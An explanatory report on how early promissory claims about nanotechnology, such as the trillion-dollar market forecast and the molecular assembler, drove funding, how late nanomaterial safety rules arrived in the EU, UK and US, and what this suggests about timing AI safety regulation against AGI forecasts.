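# Nanotechnology's Early Promises and the Timing of AI Safety Regulation

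## What is a promissory claim, and why does it matter to a regulator?

Nanotechnology is the making and use of structures about 1 to 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Governments began to fund it heavily around 2000, partly because of what its promoters predicted, and safety rules for its products followed years later. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that would match people across most or all mental work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some give dates for its arrival. Governments have to decide how much those dates should affect when they regulate.

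Officials had to make choices about money and rules before anyone could check either of two predictions, one about nanotechnology and one about AI. *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology* (Roco, 2003) repeated an estimate from 2000 that products relying on nanotechnology would have a worldwide impact of more than $1 trillion a year by 2015. Roco worked at the US National Science Foundation, which helped fund the research, and Congress was then considering bills to plan the funding over several years. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its advice to the White House on AI policy in March 2025, it said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The submission itself said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025).

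A promissory claim is a statement that a technology will deliver some result in the future, made to win money, support or permission now. The term is neutral, since the claim may turn out to be right and the person making it may believe it. "Hype" is a narrower term for promissory claims that go beyond the evidence available at the time, and anyone who uses it should show that the claim did so.

### What "nanotechnology" and "AGI" refer to

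The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the US federal research programme that has coordinated and promoted the field since fiscal year 2001, adopted the definition by size. At this scale a material has far more surface for its weight than it has in bulk, and quantum effects start to matter, so a familiar substance can react or conduct differently. An engineered nanomaterial is one deliberately made with structures in this range. Early commercial examples were fairly modest, such as sunscreens containing nanoparticles and antibacterial coatings containing silver.

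The word "nanotechnology" also has an older, more ambitious meaning. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed a molecular assembler, a machine that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time and could also copy itself. Nobody has built one, and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could. Most fears about runaway self-copying machines are about Drexler's proposal and have little to do with existing products such as sunscreen.

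Using the word "nanotechnology" for both nanoparticles and hypothetical assemblers helped the field. *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) argues that a definition by size lacks charisma, and that "remarkable dreams" made up for it. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes the name as an umbrella term that brought together existing research in materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry, which made some of the scientists uncomfortable. The ambiguity was a nuisance for regulators because toxicologists could test nanoparticles on mice but had no assemblers to test.

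AGI has a similar problem and more definitions. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception, using tasks adapted from human psychological testing. A system could plausibly meet one definition and fail the other. An AI that did most paid office work but had a poor long-term memory would be hard to classify under either.

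Money has depended on how AGI is defined. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a contract term under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause appears to have ended in April 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a report that the two companies' agreement had added a condition to the definition, requiring that the systems be able to earn early investors around $100 billion or more.

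Forecast dates also depend on how the milestone is defined, and can differ by decades as a result. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires employers to have put the machines to work. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

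### How a promise changes what gets built

Scholars in the sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, examine how people use predictions to raise resources, coordinate work and cope with uncertainty. Most people treat a prediction as a good or bad description of the future, and Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe the scholars' different approach as a shift from "looking into the future to looking at the future."

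The central finding, from Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993), is that promises turn into requirements. Borup and Konrad describe the steps. Someone offers a vague picture of a possible world. People who find it attractive ask what the technology would have to do to bring that world about, and their answers become a list of specific functions. The list then justifies what Borup and Konrad call a protected space, in practice a budget and a research project. The project's results feed a new round of promises, and over several rounds the gap between promise and technology may narrow, but it does not always. Van Lente followed this process in a research project at the chemical company Akzo, where expectations shaped the agenda and shielded the project. He also traced it at larger scales, in the rise of membrane technology and the international race for high-definition television.

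The step from promise to requirement matters most to a regulator because backing out is harder afterward. In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, Joly describes how several options narrow to one promise, the promise turns into requirements, and the requirements come to look like necessities. Fear of falling behind other countries speeds this up, as does moral pressure. Joly quotes a US under secretary of commerce who argued in a December 2004 speech that it would be unethical to try to halt progress in nanotechnology because it might feed the hungry, clean up pollution and let the blind see. In that speech, the under secretary treated nanotechnology as a necessity rather than as one of several ways to deal with hunger.

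Joly also explains how a promise can be useful without being accurate. A new technology usually performs worse than the old one at first, and it would be abandoned if investors demanded quick returns. A promise persuades them to wait. If enough people then adopt the technology, it improves because they learn to use it better, producers make it more cheaply, and other products grow up around it. The sociologist Robert Merton described the same mechanism in banking, where a rumour that a bank will fail can cause the run that makes it fail. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies these ideas to AGI. It draws on *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) for the view that promising a technology attracts the investment, talent and legitimacy that make success more likely.

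This effect has limits, because enthusiasm does not change what is physically possible, and Brown and Michael note that the past is "littered with failed futures". It is also hard to tell from case studies how much a promise influenced the outcome. Investors may have funded a technology because a confident forecast persuaded them, or because they and the forecasters could both see that the technology was close. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) goes further than the older literature and argues that talk of AGI presents one future as unavoidable and so narrows political debate. That is plausible for some speeches and essays, but someone giving an accurate warning about AGI would also say that something large was coming, so the form of a claim is not enough to determine whether it is hype.

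An inaccurate promise may also benefit some people while harming others. Joly gives the example of genetically modified crops, which their promoters presented as an answer to world hunger. Research money followed, and farming methods based on ecology, which might have had wide benefits, suffered a setback that was hard to reverse. Nobody can now establish whether those methods would have done better.

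### Why rules tend to come late

Joly notes that waiting to commit to a technology can stop it from emerging, while committing early can lock a society into the wrong one. Regulators face a similar problem, the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980. A technology is easiest to steer when its effects are still unknown. By the time they are known, firms have built factories, workers have trained and customers depend on the product, so changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct later.

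The dilemma is a tendency, with exceptions. Toxicologists can test a material before it has much of a market, and some products are easy to withdraw even after they have one. But the dilemma does explain why promissory claims influence governments so much. Early on, when a technology is easy to steer, governments have few accidents or sales figures to look at, and much of the available information comes from the people who are developing the technology and want it to go ahead.

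Even a regulator who is convinced of a hazard cannot act at once. The process usually starts when a scientific body or an agency issues a warning. Officials then work out whether existing law covers the hazard. If it does not, the legislature must pass a statute, which tends to state a general duty and leave the detail to an agency. The agency drafts a rule, invites comments, revises the text and issues it, often with a grace period before firms must comply. Meanwhile, standards committees, made up largely of engineers and scientists from industry, write the test methods needed to tell whether a product meets the rule. Finally, the agency needs inspectors, laboratories and enough legal backing to penalise firms that ignore the rule.

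Regulatory lag is the number of years between the first official warning of a hazard and the date a binding rule takes effect. It understates the full delay because the warning may come late. Roco observed in 2003 that studies of a discovery's effects on society start some time after the discovery, and that international interest in nanotechnology's effects lagged behind interest in the research.

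Each measure has its own lead time, which is the time from the decision to start until the measure works in practice. A duty to report accidents under an existing statute might take months, while a new testing institute might take years because it has to hire specialists and develop methods that other laboratories can reproduce. A rule can therefore come into force, ending the regulatory lag, before the inspectors needed to make it effective have finished training.

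Forecast dates matter to a regulator mainly because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a testing regime takes four years to build and the hazard it addresses is forecast to arrive in six. On that forecast, the regulator can wait two years before starting. If the hazard instead arrives in three years, a regulator who starts today will finish a year late, and one who waits two years will finish three years late. If the hazard arrives later than forecast, the regulator may pay for a testing regime with nothing yet to test, which is wasteful but usually easier to tolerate.

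### Truth, sincerity and action

People arguing about promissory claims often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether the forecast is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether a regulator should act on it.

Events can show whether a forecast is true only if it is specific enough to be proved wrong, and many are not. Someone has to decide which products count as relying on nanotechnology before adding up their value, and what "most economically valuable work" includes before declaring that a machine does it better than people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the AI developers' definitions suit their own roadmaps and have different commercial and regulatory consequences, so a company and its critics could agree on everything a system does and still dispute whether the forecast came true.

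Sincerity is a matter of the speaker's beliefs and motives. *Time Matters* (Selin, 2006) draws on 17 interviews with people involved in nanotechnology. One of them, a director of a Californian research initiative, said that people in politics were "more willing to say when" than scientists were. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that people whose job is to win support are more willing to give dates. Joly describes a more telling sign. Promoters of genetic modification and nanotechnology presented them to investors as a radical break with the past, but to worried citizens as nothing much out of the ordinary. An official who hears both versions has good reason to ask questions. *Technology Futures*, guidance from acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, recommends that people who offer visions of a technology's future disclose the interests behind them.

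Having an interest in a claim does not make the claim false, though. Anthropic used its expected date to support requests for government testing of AI models, tighter export controls on chips, 50 gigawatts of new power capacity, and faster government adoption of AI. Some of these measures would constrain the industry and others would help it. An official can't tell from either kind of request whether the date is right.

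Sarma and colleagues point out that two people who accept identical forecasts can reasonably disagree about whether to act, because they have different values, options and tolerance for risk. They compare AGI forecasts with the scenarios of defence planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first concluding that it is likely. On this view, a doubtful forecast can justify starting a measure that is cheap, reversible and slow to build.

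A forecast can also be correct and still give a safety regulator very little to do. Even if everyone had known in 2000 that the trillion-dollar estimate was exactly right, they would have learned nothing from it about which particles could damage a worker's lungs. Anthropic's description of powerful AI is more helpful to a regulator because it lists abilities, such as controlling laboratory equipment and working through complex tasks for weeks. An agency can start designing tests for those abilities without accepting the predicted date.

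## What was promised for nanotechnology, and what came of it?

Drexler made the earliest and largest promises for nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* he predicted that assemblers would turn cheap raw materials into almost any product, and that machines of a similar size would repair living cells from the inside, curing disease and reversing much of ageing. The book attracted a popular following, but large-scale government funding came more than a decade later and went mostly to research on materials, chemistry, electronics and medicine. The people who received it made their own promises.

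### How the initiative won its money

Mihail Roco, an engineer who had studied small particles at the University of Kentucky, joined the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1990 and started a small nanoparticle programme there. Its budget was about $3 million a year, he told Waite in *Exclusive Interview with Dr. Mike Roco of the U.S. NSF*. By 1996 he saw nanotechnology as a single discipline that could change most of industry and needed far more money. In March 1999 he got ten minutes at the White House to propose a national initiative with a budget of half a billion dollars, and the discussion lasted about two hours. More than two dozen other topics were competing for priority, and Roco (2007), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative*, recalls that few experts gave nanotechnology much chance.

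Roco then had to win over the agencies that would spend the money. *Traversing Technology Trajectories* (Klaessig, 2021) describes an August 2019 talk in which Roco explained how he did it. He had five months to get five or six agencies to call nanotechnology a top priority. He and his associates offered senior officials at each agency a "surprise", since "[i]f it's an improvement people are not interested." They offered NASA a 30% reduction in rocket weight and the National Institutes of Health a way to change metabolism. Their evidence was what Roco called "preliminary material" from a small starter project in each agency.

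Roco also recommended Smalley, the chemist who would later dispute Drexler's assembler, as a witness for a House hearing that June. Smalley had won a Nobel Prize for helping to discover spherical carbon molecules, and he was having chemotherapy for lymphoma when he testified. He said that carbon nanotubes, hollow cylinders a few nanometres across, could make fibres 100 times stronger than steel at a sixth of the weight. Lok (2013) recounts in *Nanotechnology* that he also predicted chemotherapy would be obsolete within 20 years, because nanoscale drugs would target cancer cells and spare healthy ones. Smalley died in 2005, and chemotherapy was still a standard treatment in 2019, 20 years after his testimony.

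The main advocates inside the White House were Neal Lane, President Clinton's science adviser, and Thomas Kalil, who worked on technology for the National Economic Council. According to the American Physical Society (APS), the strongest push came from the economic council, not the White House science office, which was unusual for a research programme. Lane and Kalil (2005), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, describe choosing "grand challenges" that were ambitious but plausible, and easy to explain to the public, such as detecting tumours before the eye can see them. Lane later told Lok that nanotechnology was "a good story" that members of Congress could take home to their constituents.

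Clinton announced the initiative at the California Institute of Technology on 21 January 2000. He asked his audience to imagine materials ten times as strong as steel at a fraction of the weight, and the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube. His budget would have raised federal spending on the field from $270 million to $495 million. The supporting report his administration sent to Congress, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), was subtitled "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution". Clinton was more careful about dates than Smalley had been, saying that some of the goals would take 20 years or more. He gave this as the reason for government funding, since companies would not wait that long.

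Congress then wrote the initiative into law with the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 3 December 2003. The House had first passed its bill by 405 votes to 19, and the Senate was unanimous. In the Act, legislators called for officials to consider the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop artificial intelligence beyond human capacity. They also included self-replicating machines in a study of responsible development. Klaessig traces the passages on intelligence to NSF-funded workshops held after the initiative began, where participants discussed merging nanotechnology with biology, computing and cognitive science. He argues that such ideas lay far beyond the initiative's authority, budget and timescale. In 2005 Lane and Kalil wrote that the Act's main practical result so far was more reviews and reporting.

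### Could anyone build an assembler?

The initiative's advocates had an awkward relationship with Drexler's ideas. Smalley had told Congress that scientists would soon build things "atom by atom", which sounded much like Drexler. But Roco lists fear of runaway self-copying machines among the waves of scepticism that supporters had to overcome. From 2001 to 2003, Smalley and Drexler argued in public over whether an assembler was physically possible.

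Drexler's scheme involved machines that copy themselves because a single assembler would be too slow to be of practical use. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, and an assembler that placed a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to place them all. If the assembler first copied itself, and the machines kept doubling in number, there would be about a trillion of them after 40 rounds. Together they could place the same atoms in around nine minutes.

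Smalley set out his objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. A chemical reaction involves more than the two atoms that form a bond, because neighbouring atoms also move and affect the result. To control the reaction fully, an assembler would have to hold all of these atoms at once with many tiny manipulators. But the manipulators would also be made of atoms, so too few of them would fit in a space about a nanometre wide. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom might bond to the manipulator carrying it and fail to detach.

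Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a reactive molecule in a fixed orientation and press it against a chosen spot on the workpiece, where the two would react by ordinary chemistry. He pointed to the ribosome, the structure in living cells that builds proteins from genetic instructions, as proof that molecular machines can assemble complex products without gripping every atom. Smalley replied, in an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and make only the kinds of material found in living things, so they cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. He asked what chemistry Drexler would use if he meant to do without water and enzymes, since pushing two molecules together does not by itself make them react in the desired way.

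Smalley's point about fingers therefore did little to weaken the design Drexler defended. Smalley's later point was harder to answer, because the ribosome shows only that one kind of molecular assembly works, in water and with a limited set of building blocks, and Drexler was proposing something much more general. Drexler had detailed calculations but no working example.

The Act had ordered a review of whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used in manufacturing. The phrase usually refers to molecules that arrange themselves, which chemists could already achieve in some cases, but the reviewers also considered Drexler's more ambitious ideas. Their report, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), left the dispute open. The committee accepted that theorists could calculate how Drexler's proposed machines might perform, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict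 which reactions the machines would manage or how fast, accurate and efficient they would be. It recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. That seems a fair reading of the evidence at the time, and it gave officials no grounds for predicting when assemblers would be built.

### The trillion-dollar forecast

The most widely repeated promise was a forecast by Roco and his colleagues at the NSF that sales of products incorporating nanotechnology would reach $1 trillion in 2015. They added that the work would employ 2 million people. Roco says they relied on experts in large companies in the United States, Japan and Europe, and on an international study from 1997 to 1999. They expected growth of about 25% a year. Roco (2012), in *Nanotechnology Research Directions for Societal Needs in 2020*, puts the market at about $30 billion in 2000, doubling roughly every three years. Five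 doublings turn $30 billion into $960 billion, so the forecast required that pace to hold for 15 years.

People repeated the forecast, sometimes inaccurately, in funding applications, business plans and policy documents. The consulting firm Cientifica quoted it as 200 million workers, a hundred times the original number. Other firms then published larger forecasts. In October 2004 the market research company Lux Research predicted $2.6 trillion by 2014, or 15% of the world's manufacturing output. It later raised this to $2.9 trillion, and then to $3.1 trillion by 2015.

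The National Research Council committee examined the 2004 forecast and reported that it "could not verify the basis for these estimates". It also lacked the data to make a proper estimate of its own. Lux's figures for 2004 gave some reason for caution, because 92% of the $158 billion of nanotechnology products it counted that year came from what it called established nanotechnology. This meant products such as microchips, metal alloys and the porous minerals used in oil refining, whose makers had for decades used well-understood processes that happened to produce nanoscale features. Newer technology brought in less than $13 billion. Even from the full $158 billion, sales would have had to grow by about 32% a year for ten years to reach Lux's forecast.

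In 2014 Lux reported that worldwide revenue from "nano-enabled" products, finished goods with some nanotechnology in them, had reached about $1,014 billion in 2013. Revenue had apparently reached Roco's forecast of a trillion dollars two years early. Lux's own forecasts were much less accurate. To meet its forecast for 2014, revenue would have had to rise to about two and a half times its 2013 level. Lux had also forecast roughly $1,500 billion for 2010 but later counted $339 billion, less than a quarter as much, though the two numbers may not cover the same products.

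There are reasons to be careful with the 2013 count. According to Lab Manager's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*, the NSF and the NNI's coordination office, which had made the forecast, paid part of the cost of the study. That does not make the count wrong, but it means the forecasters helped fund the check on their own forecast. The US result is also less clear than the world total. Roco told Waite that both targets were met in 2013, but his 2012 slides give the US part of the original forecast as $400 billion, and Lux counted $318 billion there in 2013.

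The employment forecast was never tested separately from the revenue forecast. Roco (2023), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years*, estimates the number of nanotechnology workers by assuming about $500,000 of revenue for each one, so a trillion dollars of revenue gives 2 million workers without anyone having to count them.

### Counting the ingredient or the whole product

Counting only the nanotechnology gives a much smaller total. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010) describes a market report that forecast worldwide sales of about $26 billion in 2015. Nanomaterials made up more than $19 billion of this, tools for working at the nanoscale about $6.8 billion, and nanoscale devices about $0.2 billion. Lux's total for 2013 is about 39 times as large, though the comparison is rough because the $26 billion was a forecast.

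| Source of the figure | Amount | Year it refers to | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF forecast, 2000 | $1,000 billion | 2015 | Products incorporating nanotechnology |
| Lux forecast, 2004 | $2,600 billion | 2014 | Products incorporating nanotechnology |
| Cientifica forecast | $2,950 billion | 2015 | Whole products, including semiconductors |
| Cientifica forecast | $1,500 billion | 2015 | Whole products, without semiconductors |
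| Lux count | $1,014 billion | 2013 | "Nano-enabled" finished products |
| Market report described by Nanowerk | $26 billion | 2015 | Nanomaterials, tools and devices only |

Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* explains the gap with the example of colour pigments. Manufacturers sell about $2 billion to $3 billion of pigment a year in the United States, and it ends up in paint, ink, plastics, textiles, cosmetics and paper. If pigment makes up 1% of the price of these goods on average, the goods sell for $200 billion to $300 billion. If the manufacturers then switched to pigment particles smaller than 100 nanometres, an analyst who counts whole products would report a new nanotechnology market worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even if pigment revenue and the price of paint had not changed. If pigment made up only half a percent of the price, the reported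 market would be twice as big.

Cientifica was open about using this method, noting in its report that its total included the full $100 price of a drug dose that might contain 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial. Lux's method would count the entire price of a car if one component contained nanoparticles.

There is a reasonable case for counting more than the ingredient's value. A processor is worth much more than its materials, and without its nanoscale features it would be slower and less valuable. Roco says his estimates cover products that need nanotechnology to be competitive, and that the value of the nanoscale component is hard to separate from that of the device around it. This test makes sense for a processor but works poorly for a painted chair. None of these totals measures how much more a product is worth than the best version without nanotechnology, which would be the more useful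 figure.

Semiconductors make the totals still harder to interpret. Chip makers had been shrinking their components for decades before the NNI, and once the features were smaller than 100 nanometres, a huge existing industry counted as nanotechnology. Cientifica's forecast nearly doubles when chips are included. Some of the growth in the trillion-dollar totals therefore comes from relabelling, though the published figures do not show how much.

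Whether the promise was kept depends on what is counted. Roco forecast sales of products incorporating nanotechnology, and Lux's count supports his forecast. Many people who repeated it spoke of a trillion-dollar "nanotechnology market", which suggests an industry selling nanotechnology itself. That industry was perhaps a fortieth of the size. Roco's original wording was defensible, but it made the promise much easier to keep than it sounded.

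### What reached the market and what did not

Medicine has some of the best records, because companies must submit their drugs to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Klaessig reports that the agency received 359 submissions for drug products containing nanomaterials between 1970 and 2015. Of these, 234 were requests to test an experimental drug in people, 62 were applications to market a new drug, and 63 were applications for generic versions. About 15% of the experimental drugs, or roughly 35, won approval, which is a slightly higher rate than for drugs without nanomaterials. The generic applications suggest that some of the originals sold well enough to be worth copying.

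These are real products, but the NNI cannot take credit for all of them, because the count begins 30 years before the initiative did. The FDA's guidance also covers particles up to 1,000 nanometres across, ten times the NNI's limit, so some of the drugs may not be nanotechnology in Roco's sense. A few dozen approvals over 45 years is steady progress, but it falls far short of Smalley's promise that nanotechnology would make chemotherapy obsolete. Roco also counts the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which use tiny fat particles to carry genetic material into cells.

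Electronics changed more visibly, and by 2010 manufacturers were producing processors with 32-nanometre technology and new kinds of magnetic memory. Oil refiners were using redesigned catalysts with nanoscale pores, and companies were also selling coatings and reinforced materials. Most of these products improved on existing ones.

The newer materials that featured in the speeches sold in small quantities. Klaessig puts world production of carbon nanotubes at a little over 250 tonnes a year and of nanoscale silver at a little over 70 tonnes. Carbon black, a fine soot that tyre makers have used since the 1930s, also has nanoscale structure, and world production is about 10 million tonnes a year. The planners of the NNI overlooked it when they wrote that major industrial markets did not yet exist. Newness does not entirely explain nanotubes' slow start, since the first patent dates from 1987.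 The National Research Council cited an estimate that nanotube makers were using at most half of their factory capacity around 2006.

No one has built an assembler, and although Roco's timetable was less extreme than Drexler's, its later stages also fell behind schedule. Roco divided future products into four generations. He expected passive materials such as coatings from about 2001, active devices such as new transistors and targeted drugs from about 2005, and systems made of many nanoscale parts around 2010. The fourth generation was systems in which each molecule had a specific structure and job, which Roco (2004) put at about 2020. Two years later the National Research Council reported his date as about 2015, and by 2012 he gave a range of 2015 to 2020 in his slides and described an example as still "in research".

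How badly the timetable failed depends on what counts as meeting it. Roco's dates were for early industrial prototypes, and researchers did publish more about molecular systems after 2015. But in 2019 he told Waite that slow progress in modelling, simulation and design had held back applications. Researchers could find a useful nanoparticle by trial and error, but that approach did not work for larger systems, which they still had no general, efficient way to manufacture. The early generations had mostly needed better materials, but nobody had the theory of design that the later ones needed.

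### Was the exaggeration justified?

Klaessig partly defends Roco's pitch. The officials who heard about lighter rockets were technically trained and knew how budgets work. They understood that Roco was making predictions, that there was little evidence for them, and that only funded research could produce more. They could also turn him down. Klaessig argues that some exaggeration is acceptable in that setting, provided the people making the claims intend to test them. Roco was fairly open about his approach. Colleagues warned him against hyperbole, but he told Lok, "You have to promise, then you have to fight to realize it."

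The money also paid for much sound research. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* puts federal investment from 2001 to 2015 at about $20.9 billion. Much of it went to universities, where it paid for student training and for laboratories that many disciplines could share. Lane and Kalil add that a specific, exciting initiative made it easier to win money for the physical sciences as a whole, which had fallen behind medical research. If the alternative was no programme at all, the overselling may have been justified.

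It is hard to know whether nanotechnology's advocates needed to promise so much to win funding. The federal budget was in surplus, the technology industry was booming, and tools such as the atomic force microscope had already sped up the science. A more modest pitch might have won much of the same money, or it might have lost to one of the two dozen rivals whose advocates were promising more.

Klaessig's defence covers only claims made to people who can discount them. The trillion-dollar forecast and the talk of enhanced human intelligence soon reached a much wider audience, including investors and members of Congress, who were less able than agency scientists to tell a forecast from a sales pitch. Some researchers at the NSF's workshops had little reason to object to the claims discussed there, because they stood to receive the grants that would test them.

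The NNI's definition of nanotechnology created a more specific difficulty for regulators. The definition was based on "unique phenomena" that appear at the nanoscale, which helped persuade officials that the field deserved a separate budget. Klaessig points out that the same words implied that a nanomaterial might be toxic in ways nobody had seen before. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency normally judged a new chemical partly by comparing it with similar chemicals already on sale. If the NNI's description was right, they could not be sure that a similar chemical existed, or that their standard tests would detect any harm.

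## How late did nanotechnology rules come, and why?

Officials in Europe and the United States heard warnings about nanomaterials between 2002 and 2004, when the big funding programmes were only a few years old. The first binding rules specific to nanomaterials took effect about nine years later for cosmetics in the European Union (EU), and more than fifteen years later for industrial chemicals in both places. Carbon nanotubes are a partial exception, because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) controlled them under an existing law.

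### From the first warnings to binding rules

In March 2002 the EPA invited scientists from Rice University to its headquarters to discuss what nanotechnology might do to the environment. Mark Wiesner, an environmental engineer, told officials that living cells had absorbed nanomaterials and that nanoparticles had accumulated in the livers of laboratory animals. He wondered whether carbon nanotubes were "the next best thing to sliced bread or the next asbestos". Absorption was a good reason to start testing, although it does not show harm by itself.

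The ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, publicised the meeting and drew a much stronger conclusion from it. Its *No Small Matter!* (2002) called on the heads of state about to meet in Johannesburg to declare an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials. The group repeated the demand in January 2003, and again that April in *Size Matters!* (2003). No government agreed to the moratorium, which would have covered every new nanomaterial, including those that people were unlikely to breathe in or swallow.

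The European Commission held its own workshop in March 2004 and noted in a preliminary risk analysis it published that shops already sold cosmetics, clothing and sporting goods made with nanotechnology. The most influential warning came that July in *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, a report the UK government had commissioned from Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering. Anthony Seaton, a specialist in occupational lung disease, served on the working group. In *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), the Responsible Nano Forum's collection of reflections on the report, he recalls that the group had little direct evidence, so it reasoned from materials that had already harmed people, using asbestos as the model for nanotubes and air pollution for rounder particles.

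The two academies made 21 recommendations, and several were specific enough for an official to carry out:

- Factories and laboratories should treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as if they were hazardous.
- Nobody should use free nanoparticles to clean up polluted groundwater until more was known about their effects.
- Chemicals law should treat the nanoscale form of a substance as a new substance.
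- A scientific committee should assess nanoparticle ingredients before they went into consumer products, and labels should list them.
- The government should fund a centre to study the risks, at a cost of £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years.

The government replied in February 2005. It welcomed the report and told its regulators to check whether their existing rules were adequate, but it did not fund the centre. The Health and Safety Executive finished its review first, and the departments responsible for the environment, food and trade soon followed. Seaton writes that the government set aside "almost no new money" for research on hazards, although a substantial research effort started, partly with EU funding. By 2009 Andrew Maynard, who had led nanotechnology safety research for the US government, could cite 45 sites worldwide where people had released free nanoparticles to clean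 soil or groundwater. David Santillo of Greenpeace, who reviewed each recommendation for the same collection, wrote "IF ONLY!" in response to those on safety assessment before sale and labelling.

The EU acted on both of those points that November, when it adopted a new Cosmetics Regulation. Since July 2013 companies have had to mark nanomaterials with the word "nano" in the list of ingredients and notify the Commission about many of them six months before sale. Rules for industrial chemicals took longer. The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, came into force in 2007 and requires manufacturers to register substances and supply safety data. In 2008 the Commission said that REACH already covered nanomaterials, although the law never mentioned them. In 2012 it accepted that the technical annexes might need to change, and in December 2018 it amended them. Since January 2020 companies have had to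 describe each nanoscale form of a substance separately and supply safety information for it.

The American rule came between the two European ones. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) describes it as the first federal environmental regulation to require reporting specifically for nanoscale materials. The EPA published it on 12 January 2017 and planned for it to take effect in May, but it took effect on 14 August, according to *EPA Issues Final Guidance on Nanotechnology Reporting Rule* (2018).

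These dates give the following regulatory lags:

| Jurisdiction and rule | First official warning | Rule in effect | Regulatory lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, cosmetics | March 2004 | July 2013 | 9 years 4 months |
| EU, industrial chemicals | March 2004 | January 2020 | 15 years 10 months |
| UK, cosmetics (EU rule) | July 2004 | July 2013 | 8 years 11 months |
| UK, industrial chemicals (EU rule) | July 2004 | January 2020 | 15 years 5 months |
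| US, reporting rule | March 2002 | August 2017 | 15 years 5 months |

The American figure depends heavily on the starting date. In March 2002 the EPA was listening to outside scientists and had reached no view of its own. The lag is ten and a half years if counted from the agency's February 2007 white paper on nanotechnology. The rules also differ in strength. The EU can block the sale of a cosmetic ingredient, while the American rule requires companies to report, once, what they already know about exposure and health effects, but not to run new tests.

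In 2024 the EU used its powers to ban several nanoscale ingredients from cosmetics, including forms of copper, gold and platinum, and shops had to stop selling the affected products by November 2025. In July 2025, however, the Commission proposed dropping the separate advance notice for cosmetics containing nanomaterials, as part of a wider effort to simplify chemicals law. Britain kept both EU rules when it left the bloc. In the United States, the 2017 rule still serves essentially to collect information, and the EPA still controls particular nanomaterials mainly through its reviews of new chemicals.

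### What companies volunteered

The British and American governments both asked companies to volunteer information before making reporting compulsory. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) explained why in the findings of a consultation held before the British scheme began. Defra had very little evidence about the risks of engineered nanomaterials, so it could not easily judge how far existing controls covered those risks or what else might be needed. Companies knew what they made, how much of it, and how their workers handled it. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering supported a voluntary scheme, provided it did not delay research on health and the environment.

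Defra launched its scheme in September 2006 and planned to run it for two years. Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme* quotes the minister, Lord Rooker, as saying it was "critical that as many companies and organizations as possible get involved". Bergeson's *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (2008) reports that Defra had received nine submissions by May 2008, two of them from universities, and none in the latest quarter. Defra then commissioned a telephone survey to find out more about the companies. The number of submissions later reached 11.

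The EPA tried harder to recruit companies for its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which opened in January 2008. Its staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and promoted the program at over 30 meetings. In the basic part of the program, companies submitted information they already had. In the "in-depth" part, they agreed to help plan and pay for new tests. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) counts 29 companies or trade associations that had submitted information on 123 materials by 8 December 2008. Four companies had agreed to in-depth testing, all for carbon nanotubes or similar carbon particles.

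To judge what was missing, the EPA compared companies' submissions with two public lists, a catalogue of nanomaterials for sale and an inventory of consumer products whose makers said or implied that they contained nanomaterials. It concluded that companies had not reported about 90% of the materials likely to be on the market. In *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund put the number of materials likely to be in commercial production at more than 1,000.

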